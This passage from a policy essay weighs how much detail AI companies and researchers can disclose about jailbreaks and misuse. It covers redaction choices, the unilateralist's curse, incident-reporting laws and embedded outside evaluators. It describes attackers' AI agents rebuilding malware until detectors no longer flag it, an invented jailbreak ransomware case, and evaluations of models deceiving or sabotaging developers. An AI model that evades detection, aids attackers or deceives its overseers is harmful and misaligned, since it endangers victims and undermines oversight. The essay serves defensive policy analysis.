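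A report can leave out more detail by naming only the class of attack. Companies that use the same names can compare cases without exchanging prompts. Guru and colleagues tried this on 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They wrote a summary of each account's activity, picked out the techniques it mentioned and matched them to ATT&CK. All 13,873 observations fitted a category.

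But the catalogue had no category for what made some attackers especially dangerous. Guru and colleagues found that these attackers had built systems in which an AI agent linked the stages of an attack and decided for itself what to do next. Because catalogues list methods that people already know, the class name given to a new attack can leave out what other defenders need to learn.

A developer can use *pooled statistics* from the same study to decide which behaviour to watch, and no reader can extract a working attack from them. Of the 832 accounts, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malicious programs. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point risk scale, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

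Pooling accounts can hide the most serious case. The espionage campaign GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so the campaign would have looked ordinary in a table of techniques. Guru and colleagues could explain the difference only by describing that campaign individually.

Readers also have to trust whoever compiled the figures. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Outsiders can't recalculate the scores, which rely partly on Anthropic's internal intelligence.

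Even totals can reveal an individual case. If a company reports 41 incidents across all its customers and 40 among customers other than hospitals, readers know that one incident involved a hospital. They may then be able to identify the hospital from a local news story about a breach. Companies can reduce this risk by merging small categories, but this also hides rare events, which may be the ones that matter most.

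Another option is to publish an outline and add the details later. This suits a weakness that the developer can fix completely. But the outline may encourage attackers to look for the weakness, and the details can lose their value in the meantime. Indicators go out of date when attackers change computers, and the developer may withdraw the model before a prompt is published, so nobody can reproduce the result. Authors who haven't committed to a date can also forget to publish the details or decide that they no longer matter.

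Finally, companies can share a *detection signature*, which is data used to recognise an attack, instead of the attack itself. The kind that reveals the least is a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The same prompt produces the same code, but working backwards from the code to a long prompt is impractical. A developer can therefore search its records for a jailbreak it has never read, but changing a single letter produces a different code, so the search finds only exact copies.

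A detector that also recognises similar wording would catch more. But if attackers can run it, they can keep changing an attack until it passes. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that did this with malicious programs. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products recognised the programs, and altered and rebuilt any that were recognised until nothing flagged them. Anthropic concluded that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get past new detections faster than defenders could produce them.

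Old signatures can still help defenders find earlier attacks, because rebuilding a program doesn't change the copies already on victims' computers. But a signature doesn't show why a safeguard failed. A developer that receives only signatures can block what others have seen but may learn nothing about the next version.

### When readers combine partial accounts

Leaving a detail out of a report may not be enough if readers can work it out with the help of other sources. Google didn't name the software with the login flaw, but it described a popular, open-source, web-based administration tool with a second login check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 administration tools are in common use and 10 fit that description. An attacker then has 10 tools to examine instead of 200, and only one if the maker of that tool announces a repair to its login check. The clues do less harm once users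 have installed the repair, which is a good reason to hold back even an anonymous description until then.

The pieces can also come from different companies. The Russian group that kept rebuilding its programs had also attacked hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi. Anthropic described how the group used AI and pointed readers to Microsoft's July report on how the group stole data and delivered the malicious programs. Anyone who reads both gets a fuller account of the operation than either company gave.

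Defenders also benefit from combining reports, and sometimes depend on it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform, and describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. No single company can see the whole of such an operation. If each company cuts details until its own report is harmless by itself, defenders may be unable to tell that the reports concern the same attacker. A shared code name for the case could solve that without revealing the method.

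Attackers seem to read what defenders write. Anthropic found that a criminal linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for extortion, had apparently collected bug bounty submissions while preparing attacks on particular companies. The criminal also claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the criminal had broken into and extorted. So an author can't assume that a technical report is safe on the grounds that only specialists would read it.

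### One invented incident in three versions

Suppose a criminal jailbreaks Company A's chatbot and makes it write a malicious program. The criminal hides the program in fake invoices and sends them to 60 dental practices over nine days in May. Seven practices open the invoice and lose access to their patient records, and three of them pay a ransom. A security firm working for one practice finds the criminal's saved conversations on a rented server. The firm hasn't tested the jailbreak on any other company's model.

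The firm writes one version of its report for the public, one for vetted developers in a confidential sharing group, and one for Company A. In the table, a line marks hazardous material that the reader would receive.

| Part of the report | Public | Vetted developers | Company A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts | Omitted | A hash of each prompt | ____ (attack text) |
| Method | "A jailbreak" | ____ (type of disguise and order of steps) | ____ (the same, with failed attempts) |
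| Model and version | Company A's chatbot | The version in use in May | The version, settings and session identifiers |
| Safeguard that failed | The check for malicious code | ____ (how the request avoided the check) | ____ (the same, with each request it blocked) |
| Harmful output | A picture of the fake invoice | A description of what the program does | ____ (program code) |
| Actor | An unidentified criminal | The criminal's alias | The alias and account names |
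| Detection signal | File names and server addresses | ____ (pattern of account use) | ____ (the same, with exact times) |
| Harm | 60 practices targeted, seven affected | The same | The same |
| Remedy | How to remove the program, and when Company A blocked the jailbreak | Tests for similar jailbreaks | The tests, with reworded prompts |

A dental practice can act on the public version. Its staff can recognise the invoice, and whoever looks after its computers can search for the file names and server addresses. A journalist or regulator can ask Company A why it took as long as it did to block the jailbreak. An attacker learns that someone got past the check for malicious code, but not how. The firm has left out how many practices paid, because the number would help criminals more than patients.

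The public still can't confirm that the chatbot wrote the program. A practice that finds the file in its records can confirm that the attack happened, but must rely on the firm's word for the AI's part in it. So Beaumont's complaint about validation would still apply to this version, even though it contains the indicators he wanted.

The vetted developers can write prompts that use the same disguise and test them on their own models. They can also search their records for the hashes, the alias and the pattern of account use, in case the criminal has been using several chatbots. A developer that finds its model vulnerable can ask the firm for the original prompts. A developer whose model passes every test learns less, because its test prompts may lack something that made the originals work. If this version leaked, a skilled attacker would get the method but would still have to write the prompts.

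Company A can do the most. It can reproduce the jailbreak, use the session identifiers to find the original conversations, and close related accounts. It can see which of the criminal's attempts its safeguards blocked and work out why the last one succeeded. It can also use the reworded prompts to check that it has stopped the method and not just one wording. It doesn't need the names of the dental practices or any of their patients' records to do this, so those are withheld even from Company A.

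Later publications could still reveal what the report left out. Suppose in August one of the vetted developers publishes a paper on a new safeguard, explains the disguise it detects and mentions that the idea came from an attack on dental practices. Anyone with the public version of the report can then fill in the missing method. The firm could avoid this by asking the vetted developers not to mention the incident when they write about the safeguard.

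## Who decides what is withheld, and who can check them

In the invented dental case, the security firm decided what each reader saw, and it had nothing to hide. If Company A had decided, it might have left out, say, the date on which it blocked the jailbreak, arguing that attackers would learn how quickly it reacts. That reason could be sincere, or the company could be embarrassed that it was slow. Readers couldn't tell which, because they would need the date to judge the reason for leaving it out.

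Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

### Who could make the decision

The company whose model someone misused usually knows the most about the incident. Its records show how often people used the jailbreak, what the model answered and how staff noticed. But the company also has the most to lose from a frank report, which could bring bad press, lawsuits or scrutiny from regulators. And because it sees only its own records, it may not know that the attacker went on to use a competitor's model, or what happened to the victims.

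Outside finders tend to favor disclosure, because publishing builds a researcher's reputation and a report with a working prompt impresses people more than one without. A finder who hopes for a bounty has the opposite incentive, and may keep quiet about a company's negligence. Finders know how their jailbreak works, but rarely know whether criminals are already using it or which details would reveal the company's detection methods.

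An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum can compare members' reports and notice that several concern the same attacker. But it depends on its members, so it has little reason to embarrass them. If a weakness makes all of them look bad, they may readily agree that the details are too dangerous to publish, and customers, victims and smaller developers have no say in that decision.

Regulators, unlike the others, can demand records and fine a company that hides them. However, they have a reason to favor secrecy, because people are much more likely to blame officials for an attack that follows a publication than for a warning that never appeared. Officials also depend heavily on what the law requires companies to send them, and they may not have engineers who can judge a jailbreak.

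An independent coordinator such as CERT/CC is probably the least biased of the five, because it sells no model and has no voters to answer to. It is also the weakest, since it can't inspect a company's records or order anyone to fix anything, and CERT/CC is already short of staff.

Each candidate has a bias or a blind spot, which is a reason to involve several of them. The result then depends on whether any one of them can act alone.

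### The unilateralist's curse

When several people who want what is best for everyone can each publish a dangerous finding, the most optimistic one may publish it even if most of them think that would do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the person who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

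The mathematics is simple. Let *V* be the true value of publishing, which is negative if publication does more harm than good. Each person estimates *V* with a random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that a given person wrongly publishes something harmful is

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

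*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose five researchers independently find the same jailbreak, and publishing the prompt has a true value of −1. Their errors in estimating that value average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, so each researcher has about a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. Even if nobody is reckless or selfish, the chance that someone publishes is about 50% with four researchers and 58% with five.

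The reverse can happen when everyone has to agree. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) illustrates this with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused. If a report has a true value of +1 but any of five parties can block it, the chance that at least one wrongly does so is again 58%.

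The table applies the same assumptions to four ways of deciding.

| Rule for five people | Chance of publishing a harmful report (*V* = −1) | Chance of suppressing a useful one (*V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 58% | 0.01% |
| Anyone may block | 0.01% | 58% |
| One named person decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |

Majority voting works well here because the five people make independent errors. If they all rely on the same summary from the company, they will tend to make the same mistake, and a vote will be little better than one person's judgement. The model also assumes good motives. If embarrassment leads a company to underrate every report by 1, it will block the useful report half the time even when it decides alone.

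For a weapons jailbreak, the first row is the greater worry. Each person who rediscovers the jailbreak and each new member of a vetted group is another person who could publish it, which is why the formula has the same form as the one for leaks. For a report on a fraud that harmed thousands of people, the second row may be worse, because a company, its competitors and a regulator could each have a plausible objection, and the victims would never get the warning.

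Bostrom and colleagues recommend a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. One way to follow it is to talk to the others. This is difficult with a jailbreak, because explaining it to them may spread the hazard, and a finder may not know who else has found it. A coordinator could help by telling each finder how many others have reported the same method and decided to wait, without sharing any prompts.

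People can also correct for the curse without talking to each other. A finder can estimate the value of publishing by assuming that everyone else who could publish has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that if true values also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two people should publish only if their own estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

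A third option is to accept a rule about who decides, even when you disagree with the decision. Bostrom and colleagues considered letting the tallest person decide. Even this arbitrary rule would remove the group's bias towards publishing, although the tallest person might have bad judgement. Deferring to an existing institution is more practical.

Critics dislike the advice to conform. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Their example of the hydrogen bomb is ambiguous. Four governments were thought to know how the bomb worked, and each kept the secret until the magazine *The Progressive* pieced it together and published it. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy let a small elite run nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was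 perhaps too soon to say whether the staff had been wrong.

The critics have a good point about misuse reports when the party asking for silence has something to hide. Deferring to a group makes sense because its members' errors partly cancel out, but a company's interest in avoiding embarrassment does not. A finder therefore has more reason to defer to CERT/CC than to the company, and hardly any reason to defer to a company that hasn't replied.

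### What four laws require

Recent laws take a small part of the decision about what to withhold away from companies by requiring them to report certain incidents to a government. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act already covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply.

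Under SB 53, a developer must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute lists four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control over a model, or a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk is a risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

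None of these covers a jailbreak that has harmed nobody, or most of the crimes that companies have described in their own reports. The criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations demanded ransoms far below $1 billion, so that case would almost certainly not have met California's threshold.

Developers send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from the public. According to the codified section on CounselStack, a report gives the date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the office or the state's attorney general may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident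 reports from the state's Public Records Act, so the public can't request them, but the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information starting in 2027.

California keeps the whole document confidential, even though a date and a short statement would rarely help an attacker. The summary may not reveal much either, because if only one incident qualifies in a year, the office can hardly describe it without identifying the company.

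New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 also covered critical failures of a developer's technical controls if they demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could have qualified before anyone used it. The final version, signed in March 2026, moved closer to California's definitions but kept a 72-hour deadline, much shorter than California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final version defines catastrophic risk as California does and requires the same four pieces of information. Developers therefore apparently no longer have to report a jailbreak that has caused no harm.

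Reports in New York go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will also issue annual reports. The state's general freedom-of-information law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety.

In Illinois, developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 in the most urgent cases, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The law exempts certain information from freedom-of-information requests, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The agency's own report combines information about incidents, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the report must not compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier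 AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised, so Illinois probably doesn't require reports of harmless jailbreaks either.

The EU's threshold is lower. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A *serious incident* includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Grok images might qualify as a fundamental rights violation, though they would fall well outside California's definition. The Code of Practice gives companies two to 15 days to file an initial report, depending on the harm.

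A jailbreak that has led to no such harm isn't a serious incident. The AI Office may still learn of it, because companies that sign the Code must update their *model report*, an account of a model's risks and safeguards, if something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. A universal jailbreak for weapons advice could do that.

Under the Code, a report should also go well beyond a short statement, describing the chain of events and analysing the root cause, including the inputs used and how anyone got around the safeguards. A report on a jailbreak could therefore contain the method and perhaps the prompt. This gives the EU a better reason than California to keep reports confidential, and the Act requires confidentiality for trade secrets and matters of public or national security. But neither the Act nor the Code provides for a regular public summary of incidents.

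| Law | Must a company report a harmless jailbreak? | Who receives reports | What authorities keep from the public | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services | The whole incident report | Annual anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Apparently not | Office in the Department of Financial Services | At least trade secrets and records that could endanger life or safety | Annual reports by the office |
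| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Certain information the Act exempts | Combined information about incidents |
| EU AI Act and Code | No, but it may require an updated model report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Trade secrets and security matters, among others | No regular summary of incidents |

None of the four laws requires the authority to pass an attack method on to other developers, who still depend on voluntary sharing to learn about it. The laws also let companies decide whether to publish misuse reports and what to include in them.

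SB 53 has a better rule for documents other than misuse reports. When a company publishes its safety framework or a report on a new model, it may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. If the same rule applied to misuse reports, a company could still hide a delay, but it would have to give a reason that an investigator could later check against the full version.

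### What outside evaluators may publish

Someone could also check a company's reasons for withholding details by reading the full report before publication. Anthropic and OpenAI recently began letting outside evaluators work in their offices, under terms that govern what the evaluators may tell the public.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. But it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

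METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a concern about competitors more than attackers. A company may honestly believe that faster competitors would be dangerous, but it also profits from slowing them down.

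METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had removed something, and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It used this right to publish a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, although some of the removed material was hard even to describe without revealing it. Readers therefore know roughly how much was withheld, but they still have to trust METR about what it was.

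Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and METR discussed the redactions in the public version alongside the company's argument. A misuse report needs a similar check, in which someone with no product to protect compares the full and public versions.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods before publication, so the company can ask for a delay as well as cuts. The details vary by organisation.

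Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo calls this right to explain its own limits "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

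The nonprofit lab Transluce has six weeks for its embedded assessment pilot with OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can disclose what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If they disagree about a cut, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the complete findings whether or not there is an appeal.

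That last term is the most useful one to copy, because it lets an evaluator who has to remove a detail still show it to someone with authority over the company's managers. The committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so it isn't a complete outsider, but it has less reason than the safety team to hide the safety team's mistakes. The access itself is narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) draws this contrast, and Transluce agrees that the two aren't comparable.

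These arrangements barely cover misuse incidents. OpenAI's first assessments concern models during training and internal use. Apollo is checking whether models undermine their developers' control, METR is examining misbehaviour in a large training run, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. METR's published work at Anthropic has covered sabotage by models and the speed of AI research. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but an evaluator who tests whether a model could help with a weapon doesn't learn from this what customers have done with the model. None of these assignments includes checking a company's files on banned accounts to see what it left out of its public reports.

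An evaluator could check what a company withholds by reading a random sample of cases, including ones the company never published, and reporting how often the omitted details would have helped an attacker and how often they were only embarrassing. Customers' private conversations in the files would be an obstacle, but removing names and unrelated messages would leave most of what the evaluator needed.

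Trusting an evaluator's verdict also has a drawback. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where publishing evidence rarely helps anyone do harm. Publishing evidence about jailbreaks can, so some verdicts will have to stay opaque. But if evaluators never explain why they approved a cut, other companies can't learn which cuts are acceptable. Evaluators could publish their criteria, along with invented examples of cuts they would accept and reject.

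### Protecting a finder without protecting an attacker

People outside a company who find jailbreaks are another check on it, because they can contradict what the company says. But a researcher who jailbreaks a model to test it may break the same terms of service as a criminal, perhaps with the same prompt, and the company could close the researcher's account or sue. In aviation, the FAA waives penalties only for inadvertent violations, which wouldn't protect a researcher who breaks the rules on purpose. A *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish people who meet certain conditions, therefore has to depend on how researchers carried out the test and what they did with the result.

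Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies make two promises to researchers. The legal promise would be not to sue over good-faith research that followed the company's disclosure rules. The technical promise would be to protect researchers' accounts, either by letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance or by offering a transparent appeal to people whose accounts were suspended.

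By then, several companies offered researchers some legal protection, mainly for traditional security research. But Meta and Anthropic reserved sole discretion to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. A researcher with an embarrassing finding couldn't rely on this protection, because the company that wanted the finding kept quiet would also decide whether it applied.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which has a more precise version. Signatories promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public, or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's published disclosure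 procedure.

Under that procedure, the company can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase a systemic risk. This is much better for finders than Anthropic's rule for weapons jailbreaks, which requires the company's consent to publish even after a fix. But a weapons jailbreak could well qualify for the exception, and the company would be the first to decide whether it did. The promise covers evaluators whom companies select under published criteria, so it may not cover someone who comes across a jailbreak at home.

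The bounty platform HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The safe harbour does not protect people who test other companies' systems.

An attacker would fail several of the EU conditions. Someone who extorts a hospital has endangered the public and threatened a victim, and reporting the jailbreak afterwards doesn't change that. The ShinyHunters case suggests that a report alone doesn't prove good faith. The protection should cover only the test itself and leave everything else the person did open to prosecution.

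Some honest researchers are harder to classify because they may want the model to produce real weapons instructions to prove that a jailbreak is serious, which would leave a dangerous document on a home computer. A safe harbour could require researchers to stop once the model begins to comply, and let the company or an approved specialist test how much further it would go. Stopping early would slightly weaken the researcher's evidence, and a company could use that as an excuse to dismiss the report, so the company should have to run the test within a fixed time.

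No company can promise immunity from criminal law. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but its policy is about testing and correcting security flaws. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot give forbidden advice may not count as a security flaw, for the same reason that it fits badly in the CVE catalogue. State AI laws don't fill the gap. Illinois, for example, protects employees who report violations in good faith, as BillTrack50 notes, but this doesn't help outside researchers, who don't work for the company they report on.
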